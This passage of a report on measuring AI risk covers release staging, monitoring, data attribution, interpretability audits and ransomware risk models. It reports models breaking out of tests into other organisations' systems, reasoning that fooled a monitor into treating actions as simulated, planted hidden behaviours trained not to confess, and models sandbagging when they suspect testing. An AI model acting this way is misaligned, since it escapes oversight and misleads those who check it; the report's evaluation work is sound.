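A developer can also release a model in stages and watch what happens before expanding access. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an optional early phase for users willing to give direct feedback. Anthropic divides access by risk. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Staged or restricted release limits the damage if the tests were wrong, but it can miss problems. Volunteers and approved organisations differ from the general public, a small group will rarely encounter an uncommon failure, and a trial of a few days cannot show a harm that takes months to develop.

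Monitoring after release observes real use, so it avoids the problem of an artificial setting. People can read samples of conversations, but for models that act on their own, developers commonly use a second model to review the first one's actions and reasoning. Monitoring worked reasonably quickly for GPT-4o, where OpenAI recognised the problem within about three days of starting the rollout. However, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, and Anthropic's incidents exposed a serious limit. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

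Removing the reasoning is not a general solution. In the incident with the internal research model, the same monitor raised an alert only because the model had written that it was causing harm. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run, reliably detected all of this behaviour, but the company built them after it knew what to look for. A monitor that reads only conversations also has no information about what happens to people afterwards. It could not distinguish a user whom ChatGPT had helped from one whom it had pleased and misled, unless somebody had defined the difference and trained the monitor to detect it.

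Incident reports let one developer learn from another's failures. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found three incidents within a day. But early reports can be wrong or incomplete. Anthropic's first explanation was wrong, and its first search missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. That incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

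Reports also give little indication of how common a failure is, because they cover only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations in the July report but reached only two, and neither had detected the intrusion.

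## Looking for causes in the training data and inside the model

Test scores and incident reports record what a model did in particular situations. An assessor who knows why the model did it can work out where else the model is likely to do the same. For example, anyone who knew that the skin-cancer network relied on surgeons' ink marks could predict that it would do badly on unmarked skin. Knowing the cause also suggests a repair, such as cropping the marks out of the training images.

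Researchers look for the causes of a model's behaviour in its training data and inside the trained network. *Data attribution* means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. *Interpretability* is the study of the calculations that the network's weights carry out.

### Retraining without an example

In the ideal experiment, a developer removes one document from the training data, retrains the model with everything else unchanged and compares the two models. Testing each of a million documents this way would take a million retraining runs. The developer of a leading model can't afford even one, so researchers try to estimate the result from the existing model.

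The usual tool is the *influence function*, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it in this form:

influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the query, a case that shows the behaviour under investigation. The gradient g(z) lists how much the model's loss on z would change if each weight rose slightly, and g(q) is the same list for the query. The superscript T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. H, the *Hessian*, is a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the query's loss if the developer retrained the model without z.

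Training on each example moves the weights towards values that lower the loss on that example. Without z, training would therefore end at different weights. The curvature determines how much the weights change, and g(q) converts that change into an effect on the query.

The straight line through the origin fitted to (1, 2), (2, 4) and the tampered point (3, 9) is small enough to check by hand. Its slope is 37/14, and it predicts 26.43 at x = 10. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the tampered point is (7.93 − 9) × 3, or −3.21, and the curvature summed over all three points is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Removing the point should therefore change the slope by −3.21/14, or −0.23, and the prediction at x = 10 by −2.30. The table compares such estimates with the result of actually refitting the line:

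| Point removed | Estimated change in prediction | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +0.46 | +0.49 |
| (2, 4) | +1.84 | +2.57 |
| (3, 9) | −2.30 | −6.43 |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order, but the tampered point's true effect is almost three times its estimate. The formula assumes that a removal changes the weights only slightly, and removing one of only three points changes them too much. Removing one document among millions usually fits the assumption, but removing a large group of similar documents may not.

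### Why large models need approximations

The Hessian is a table with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, it has a billion billion entries and is far too large to invert, so researchers use simpler approximations. The crudest method, GradSim, ignores curvature and compares the two gradients directly. K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the table from two much smaller tables. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used a refinement called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time. When they read the most influential examples, they found that surface features of the text seemed to matter more than its meaning.

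The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop earlier, and real networks have many of the flat directions that singular learning theory describes. The two-input model that fits its data whenever a + b = 2 has one, because raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so H has no inverse. Researchers usually get around this by adding a little artificial curvature, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Bae and colleagues showing that the result no longer estimates the effect of retraining without the example.

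### Comparing predictions with actual retraining

To check an attribution method, researchers remove a random part of the training data, such as 1%, and use the method to predict the loss on a query for a model trained on the rest. They then train that model and measure its loss. They repeat this with many random subsets and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the method put every subset in the right order, and guessing scores about 0. The score depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size, so the three estimates for the straight line would get a 1.

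*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports the best results. Its method works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate exactly how the query's loss responds to a tiny change in the weight given to each example, rather than approximating the effect from the trained model's weights. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and removed 1% of the fine-tuning data at a time. MAGIC scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Its accuracy declined when they removed larger shares, up to 20%, because the effect of removing many examples is not the sum of their separate effects.

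Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so explaining 100 answers would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this by running the calculation on combinations of queries and estimating the individual results from those. The largest language model they tried had 92 million parameters.

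MAGIC also predicts what would have happened in one particular run, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. A developer who removes bad data and trains again with a new seed may get a different result. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues criticise traditional methods for ignoring this randomness. McCoy's 100 copies of BERT all learned from the same examples, so no document could explain why one copy did better than another on the grammar test.

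*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a less compute-intensive way of tracing an example's effect through training. Existing versions assumed a simple rule for adjusting the weights, but most developers use AdamW, which keeps a running record of past gradients and gives each weight its own step size. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation between the estimated effects and those found by actual retraining from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for the billion-parameter Llama 3.2-1B. The ranges reflect different learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. Larger steps gave worse estimates.

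Estimates were also worse for examples the model saw earlier, because small errors add up over the remaining steps. This is discouraging for pretraining, which has far more steps than these experiments did. The high scores all come from small models or short fine-tuning runs, so they aren't evidence that anyone can trace a leading model's behaviour to its pretraining data.

### Finding the right documents

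A good correlation shows that a method can predict the effect of removing data at random. An assessor usually wants to find particular documents, such as those that taught the model a false claim about a medicine. To test whether influence functions can find such text, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small GPT-2-style models. One model in each pair learned from a full text collection, and the other from the same collection without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took the questions that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions traced its answers to the removed sentences.

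For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples came from the removed set. The figure was at most 30% for "the boy hurt himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%, and at most 35% for facts. Many of the examples from outside the removed set were still relevant. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for instance, the method might return sentences that mentioned Paris but not France.

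Removing the sentences that support a fact also lowered accuracy less than one might expect. Among facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the model trained on all the data got 20.5% right, and the model trained without those sentences still got about 17%. The second model may have guessed from related facts or from which answers are common. Similarly, a model might still give the right answer after a developer deletes every document that states a dangerous fact.

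Attribution is also harder when many documents contain the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up computer function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of the right documents made the top 50. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

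They traced part of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a token in the document a probability of p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore has its gradient cut to a hundredth, even if it is the token that states the fact. Averaging over the whole document then buries what is left. Yu and colleagues removed the factor (1 − p) and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

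Keyword search did well in their tests too, so it makes sense to try it first. It can't help with subliminal learning, because the data contain no mention of the trait.

The main limit of data attribution is that it explains a behaviour somebody has already noticed. *Concept Influence* (2026), for example, defines each score in relation to a chosen "behavior of interest". OpenAI could have used attribution to investigate GPT-4o's flattery after users complained, but before that it had no flattering answer to use as a query. A developer could list possible behaviours and run the calculation for each, but the list may be incomplete, which is also a problem when predicting behaviour before training.

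### Searching a model for a hidden behaviour

An investigator using interpretability can search a network's activity for anything suspicious without starting from a query or needing the training data. The best way to test whether this works is to plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator who has not been told what it is can find it.

Marks and colleagues ran an early audit of this kind in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess to it.

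The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and write its standing instructions, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the success rates over all 56 models:

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
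| Chat, plus many generated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools work by changing what the model has to write. A model that has learned not to confess to a behaviour as an assistant may still reveal it when continuing a document or writing the user's side of a conversation. None of these tools requires access to the weights. They helped only because another model generated many varied prompts for the investigator. When the investigator wrote the prompts itself, the same tools succeeded 34.5–35.0% of the time, no better than chat alone.

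Tools for examining the network's internals helped less. On models trained on documents with the weaker defence against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same defence, the rate was 34.4% with these tools and 33.5% without them. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

The investigator is partly at fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate clues without improving the audit, because the investigator used it too little, could not separate the clues from noise or failed to turn them into a hypothesis. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools. But the investigator was allowed ten guesses, which is generous, and knew that there was something to find, which an assessor of a real model doesn't know.

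### What single neurons reveal

Late in 2026, researchers reported that the insides of language models may be easier to read than most of the field had believed. They studied neurons, the units in a network's layers. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, which determines how much it contributes to the calculation. Early studies found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

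In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2–4% would leave 40,000 to 80,000 of them unexplained.

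Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion for Anthropic by looking at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. One neuron in a small Llama model pushes towards the word "John" in two questions that otherwise have little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This agrees with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026), which found that a model's calculations can be described as economically with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

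A readable neuron is useful to an assessor only if its description predicts when the neuron activates. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical study from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is impressive, but less so for a neuron that rarely activates. If a neuron activates on one passage in 1,000, and the second model is right 95% of the time on both passages that activate it and passages that don't, only about 2% of the passages the model picks will activate the neuron.

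Behaviour also depends on many neurons at once. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of the network and raise the loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that a small share of the neurons has most of the effect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to read those needed for a single token in the largest model. Software can read them faster, but somebody still has to work out how their contributions combine.

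The main gain for risk measurement so far is that inspecting a model takes less work. An assessor can compare a fine-tuned model with its original neuron by neuron, without first training an autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the task. These results don't give the probability that a model will fail in use. A neuron that represents poisons will be active in both safe and dangerous answers about poisons, so finding it does little to help predict which answer the model will give.

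### Is this evidence good enough for assurance?

The best argument for using internal evidence is that it can expose problems that test scores miss. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model through further training, called *unlearning*, and then check that its score on questions about the subject has dropped. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An assessor who saw only the lower score would have concluded that the danger was gone, although a suitable prompt or a little more training might bring it back. Internal evidence could also help with models that behave well because they detect a likely test. That detection may leave signs inside the network even when the model's output doesn't mention it.

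The case against interpretability tools is that they can produce convincing explanations when there is nothing to explain. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) write in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods give plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance.

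An assessor can guard against this by running the same tool on a random network and on a normal model without the suspected behaviour. If the tool produces similar explanations for these and for the model being assessed, its explanation is not evidence of what causes the behaviour. A better check is to change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted on new questions. OpenAI ran this kind of check on the "toxic persona" pattern in GPT-4o.

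A finding that passes these checks deserves much more weight than a search that finds nothing, even if the tool is imperfect. Suppose 100 models in 1,000 have a hidden problem, and an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The audit will miss 42 of the 100 and clear 942 models in total, so a clean result lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to 4.5%, which is useful but falls well short of an assurance of safety. At the 34.4% success rate of the internal tools on models trained on conversations, the probability would fall only to 6.8%. Real audits also raise false alarms, and AuditBench can't show how many, because every model in it had a hidden problem.

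### What outside assessors can see

How much an outsider can do depends on access. The methods need very different things:

| Method | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | A chat window or programming interface |
| The best AuditBench tools | Control over the raw text that the model continues |
| Reading neurons or activations | The weights |
| Comparing a model with its earlier version | Both sets of weights |
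| Influence functions | The weights and the training data |
| MAGIC | The weights, the data and a repeatable training run |

Customers of the leading commercial models normally get only the access in the first row. Government testers such as AISI sometimes get a model before release, but not necessarily with its weights or training data. Interpretability researchers outside the companies mostly study open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether the neuron results apply to commercial models with unpublished designs. Even for open-weight models, developers rarely publish the full training data, so outsiders can examine the neurons but can't trace a behaviour to the documents that caused it.

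AuditBench suggests that a developer could help outside assessors considerably without handing over the weights, by letting them choose the raw text through a restricted interface. This control by itself did not help the AuditBench investigator, but the success rate reached 58.0% when another model generated many varied passages, which assessors could arrange for themselves. Control over the raw text also lets assessors get around some of the model's safeguards, so the developer would have to limit who gets it.

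Data attribution is harder to open to an assessor, because training data may be private, valuable or under copyright. A developer could instead run the calculation itself on questions that the assessor chooses, but the assessor would then have to trust the result. The assessor could partly check it with Yu and colleagues' method. Before training, the assessor gives the developer several hundred documents about invented facts to mix into the data. After training, the developer traces the model's answers about those facts back to documents in the training data, and the assessor, who knows which documents contain the facts, counts how many of them the developer found.

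## Turning test results into an estimate of harm

The methods so far all measure the model. If a model solves 55% of a set of hacking problems, that score is evidence of its ability, but it doesn't measure risk. Harm also depends on how many criminals use the model, how often they attack, how good their targets' defences are and how much a successful attack costs the victim. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model.

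A *risk model* is an explicit chain of events by which a system's abilities lead to harm, with a probability or quantity for each step. To build one, an assessor chooses a scenario, splits it into steps, estimates the probability or quantity for each step without AI, estimates how much AI would change it, and combines the results. The estimate without AI matters because criminals already do a great deal of damage with older tools. *Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's success at a task beyond what they could achieve with the tools they already had.

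### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works back to its causes. Suppose the accident is the theft of a company's customer records. The thief has to get into the network and then copy the records without being stopped, so the tree joins these events with an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply. The thief can get in with a stolen password, which works 10% of the time, or through unpatched software, which works 20% of the time. An OR gate joins these routes. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. If the copying then succeeds half the time, the theft succeeds 14% of the time.

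An *event tree* works forwards from a first event to its possible outcomes. Once an intruder is inside a company's network, monitoring might catch them 70% of the time. If it doesn't, backups might save the company's files 80% of the time. The worst outcome, in which both fail, has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. It can include a cause that affects many steps at once, which simple trees handle badly. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a new AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak at hacking. If it is strong, each step succeeds 80% of the time, and if it is weak, 20%. The chance of completing the attack is the average of 0.8¹⁰ and 0.2¹⁰, which is 5.4%. Averaging the success rate of each step first, to get 50%, and then multiplying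 the ten averages gives 0.1%, so it underestimates the chance by a factor of about 55.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to a 1975 US study of reactor safety. The trees suit reactors and aircraft because engineers design each part and can list most of the ways it might fail. A valve can stick open or shut, for example, and maintenance records show how often this happens. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI system, whose wrong answers can look just like its right ones. A fault tree for such a system will contain only the failures somebody thought of, and the rest belong in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row.

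Touzet and colleagues found that all five fields they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. They think the opacity of current AI models makes such guarantees hard to give. AI risk management therefore has to rely more on probability estimates than nuclear safety does.

### SaferAI's model of ransomware

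Deliberate misuse is easier to model than malfunction, because criminals already carry out attacks without AI and investigators have recorded the steps. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit organisation in Paris, published a general method and an application to cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, which for misuse comes down to one multiplication:

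annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it.

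Their fullest example is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. A gang breaks in, copies the firm's data, encrypts its files and demands money. For the world without AI, the estimate is

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The estimate of ten gangs rests on a chain of rough assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger operators, and assume that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They then assume that 40% of the gangs attack firms of this kind, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those that do both break in through software flaws. With less or more generous assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1 to 40 gangs.

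They also checked whether the result was plausible. Scaled up to all 700 groups and individuals, their figures imply about $600 million a year in ransoms, reasonably close to a published worldwide total of $813 million for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in their estimate, and this check doesn't cover the rest, which is the cost of recovery.

### How experts and language models supplied the numbers

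The next step is to estimate how AI changes each input. No data connect a test score to the number of successful break-ins, so the researchers relied on *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting people's estimates. They chose two tests as indicators. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws, which they ranked by difficulty with the help of a language model. For several tasks in each test, they asked experts to estimate each input if the gangs had an AI system that could do that task and all the easier ones.

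The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again. This one scenario required 50 such estimates from each person.

The discussion raised factors that no hacking test measures. For example, some experts doubted that AI would create many new gangs, because the hardest part of entering the business is being accepted by a ransomware operator. At least one operator demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. The indicators also fit some inputs poorly. Murray and colleagues linked the chance that a victim pays to Cybench scores, though they say neither test is ideal for ransom negotiation.

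Turning an actual score into an input was also awkward, and Murray and colleagues call their procedure imperfect. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from an OpenAI system that had found 5 of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the method treats the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found only two of them.

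Nine scenarios would have needed thousands of estimates, so the study used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented security experts. Only the ransomware scenario for smaller firms had human estimates for comparison. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts expected a much larger rise in total harm from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large.

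The humans were not a reliable standard either. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and had apparently ignored that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

### What the estimates show

The researchers drew 100,000 random samples from the simulated experts' ranges and multiplied them through the model, a technique called *Monte Carlo simulation*. These are the results for ransomware against smaller firms, in annual losses:

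| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first range spans a factor of about 200. It describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, so a single bad year could fall outside it. The simulated experts were also less uncertain than the human ones, which suggests that the range should be wider. The $102 million estimated without AI is a simple product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The similarity of the two figures therefore does not show that AI made no difference.

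AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, it appeared to reduce harm. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down, which is possible. But part of the fall came from the shape of their ranges. For quantities, the model calculates an average as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

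If the number of gangs is most likely 10 and could be anywhere from 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 5–15, the average drops to 10. The estimated harm falls by about a quarter because the expert sounded more certain, although nothing about the attackers has changed.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assume that criminals have full access to the AI system's abilities and don't model how defenders would respond, both of which could make the estimates too high. They also leave out new kinds of attack, which could make the estimate of overall risk too low.

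### When the inputs are wrong together

A smaller example shows why such ranges are hard to interpret. Suppose criminals make between 50 and 500 attempts a year, between 1% and 10% of them succeed, and each success costs between $1 million and $100 million. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $0.5 million a year, and multiplying the three highest gives $5 billion.

If the inputs are independent, those extremes overstate the likely range. If each input has a 5% chance of being above its upper limit, the chance that all three are is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Usually a high value for one input is combined with a middling or low value for another, so the errors partly cancel.

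But the errors may not be independent. All three inputs depend on how good the AI system is at hacking, which the assessor knows only roughly. If it is better than the tests suggested, more people will try, more of their attempts will succeed, and they will reach larger targets. The table treats each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale and varies how strongly the inputs move together:

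| Correlation between inputs | 90% range of annual loss | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $3 million to $840 million | $220 million |
| 0.5 | $1.1 million to $2.3 billion | $740 million |
| 1 (always move together) | $0.5 million to $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The middle estimate is $50 million in every row, but the average loss rises more than elevenfold from the first row to the last. These averages are imprecise because they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, especially above its upper limit. Still, an assessor who wrongly assumes independence will report a range that is too narrow and an expected loss that is too low.

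Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating the links between inputs takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45. SaferAI's method captures some of these links by tying the inputs to test scores and by taking all the values in each sample from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about one input can be pessimistic about the rest. However, it leaves out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success.

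Murray and colleagues also point out that the estimates for every scenario would be too low if testers failed to draw out a model's full ability or the model deliberately underperformed. The estimates leave out the probability of this, which Murray and colleagues expect to outweigh any other input once it is included. The omission is serious because models now often suspect that they are being tested.

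### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can sometimes measure uplift instead of asking experts to guess it. Language models outperform human experts on several written biology tests, which has raised fears that the models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ability helps beginners in a real laboratory.

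From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups, with 76 people using the internet without AI and 77 using the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first got four hours of training in using language models. The participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions, and the people who judged their results did not know who had used AI.

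The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval is too wide to show that the models didn't help. It is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. With so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need about 320 people in each group.

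Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. People with AI also got further through the work, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. More of them might have succeeded with more time.

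The trial is strong evidence against inferring harm directly from written tests, because models that gave expert-level answers on such tests did not bring novices close to expert-level success. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the danger from AI today. Its models date from mid-2025, and later ones are far more capable. The participants also had an advantage over a real attacker, who would first have to obtain a fully equipped laboratory, but they were at a disadvantage because they could not ask anyone for help and had to stop after eight weeks. The trial did not test whether a trained biologist would gain more or less from the same model.

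Using the estimate for a typical task in a risk model would replace an expert's guess with a measured range, 0.74 to 2.62, for one kind of user and one generation of models. This would be an improvement, but a trial like this takes months, and developers have usually released newer models by the time it is published. Tests such as Cybench are less direct but take far less work to repeat, which is why SaferAI used them.

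### Can anyone check a risk model?

Nobody can check a model of AI-enabled catastrophes against past cases, the way an insurer can compare a model of flood damage with records of past floods, because these catastrophes haven't happened and the model is meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on this and other problems with 22 experts, who did not agree on what standard of validation would be enough. Their paper is not an outside review, since several of its authors, including Murray, work at SaferAI, but it is frank about the weaknesses of the approach.

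One partial check on the model is to change an input and see how much the result changes. If doubling the number of gangs barely affects the ranking of two safeguards, an error in that number matters little for choosing between them. But a model with stable results can still be wrong. Another check is to test one link at a time, as Hong and colleagues did. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before such trials and compare them with the results.

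SaferAI has also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice errors in a risk model. Murray and colleagues altered three of the model's twelve probabilities before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that a careful expert can spot clear errors, but the test involved only one expert and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

If language models serve as simulated experts to help estimate the danger from language models, a flaw they share could bias both the system under assessment and the assessment. The workshop's participants also left open how often to update a risk model, but generally favoured doing so when the evidence changes, such as when a much more capable model comes out, rather than only on fixed dates.

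### Whether to put numbers on it

The main argument for numbers is that they help people find out where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may mean very different things, but if one expects 10 gangs and the other 40, they can argue about the number of gangs. A numerical prediction can also be shown to be wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage would probably be accepted whether damage rose tenfold or not at all. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, somebody has to find the faulty input.

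The main argument against these models is that their results look more precise than they are. Participants in the workshop doubted that more detailed models were worth building when the data are this poor, since each extra step needs another guess. They also noted that most models cover only a few scenarios, so the total is closer to a lower limit than to an estimate of the whole risk. People can easily quote a figure such as $103 million without its range or the list of things it leaves out.

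On balance, numerical estimates seem worth making if they come with their ranges and assumptions, because assessors who avoid them still have to guess the same quantities, but less openly. Even a very wide range can be enough for some decisions. Suppose a safeguard would halve the losses from ransomware against smaller firms. With losses between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, it would save between $4.4 million and $875 million a year. At a cost of $1 million a year, it would be worth buying even at the low end of that range. If it cost $100 million a year instead, the savings could be more or less than the cost, and the buyer would need better evidence about whichever input contributes most to the width of the range.

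## Weighing risk against benefit when the estimate is uncertain

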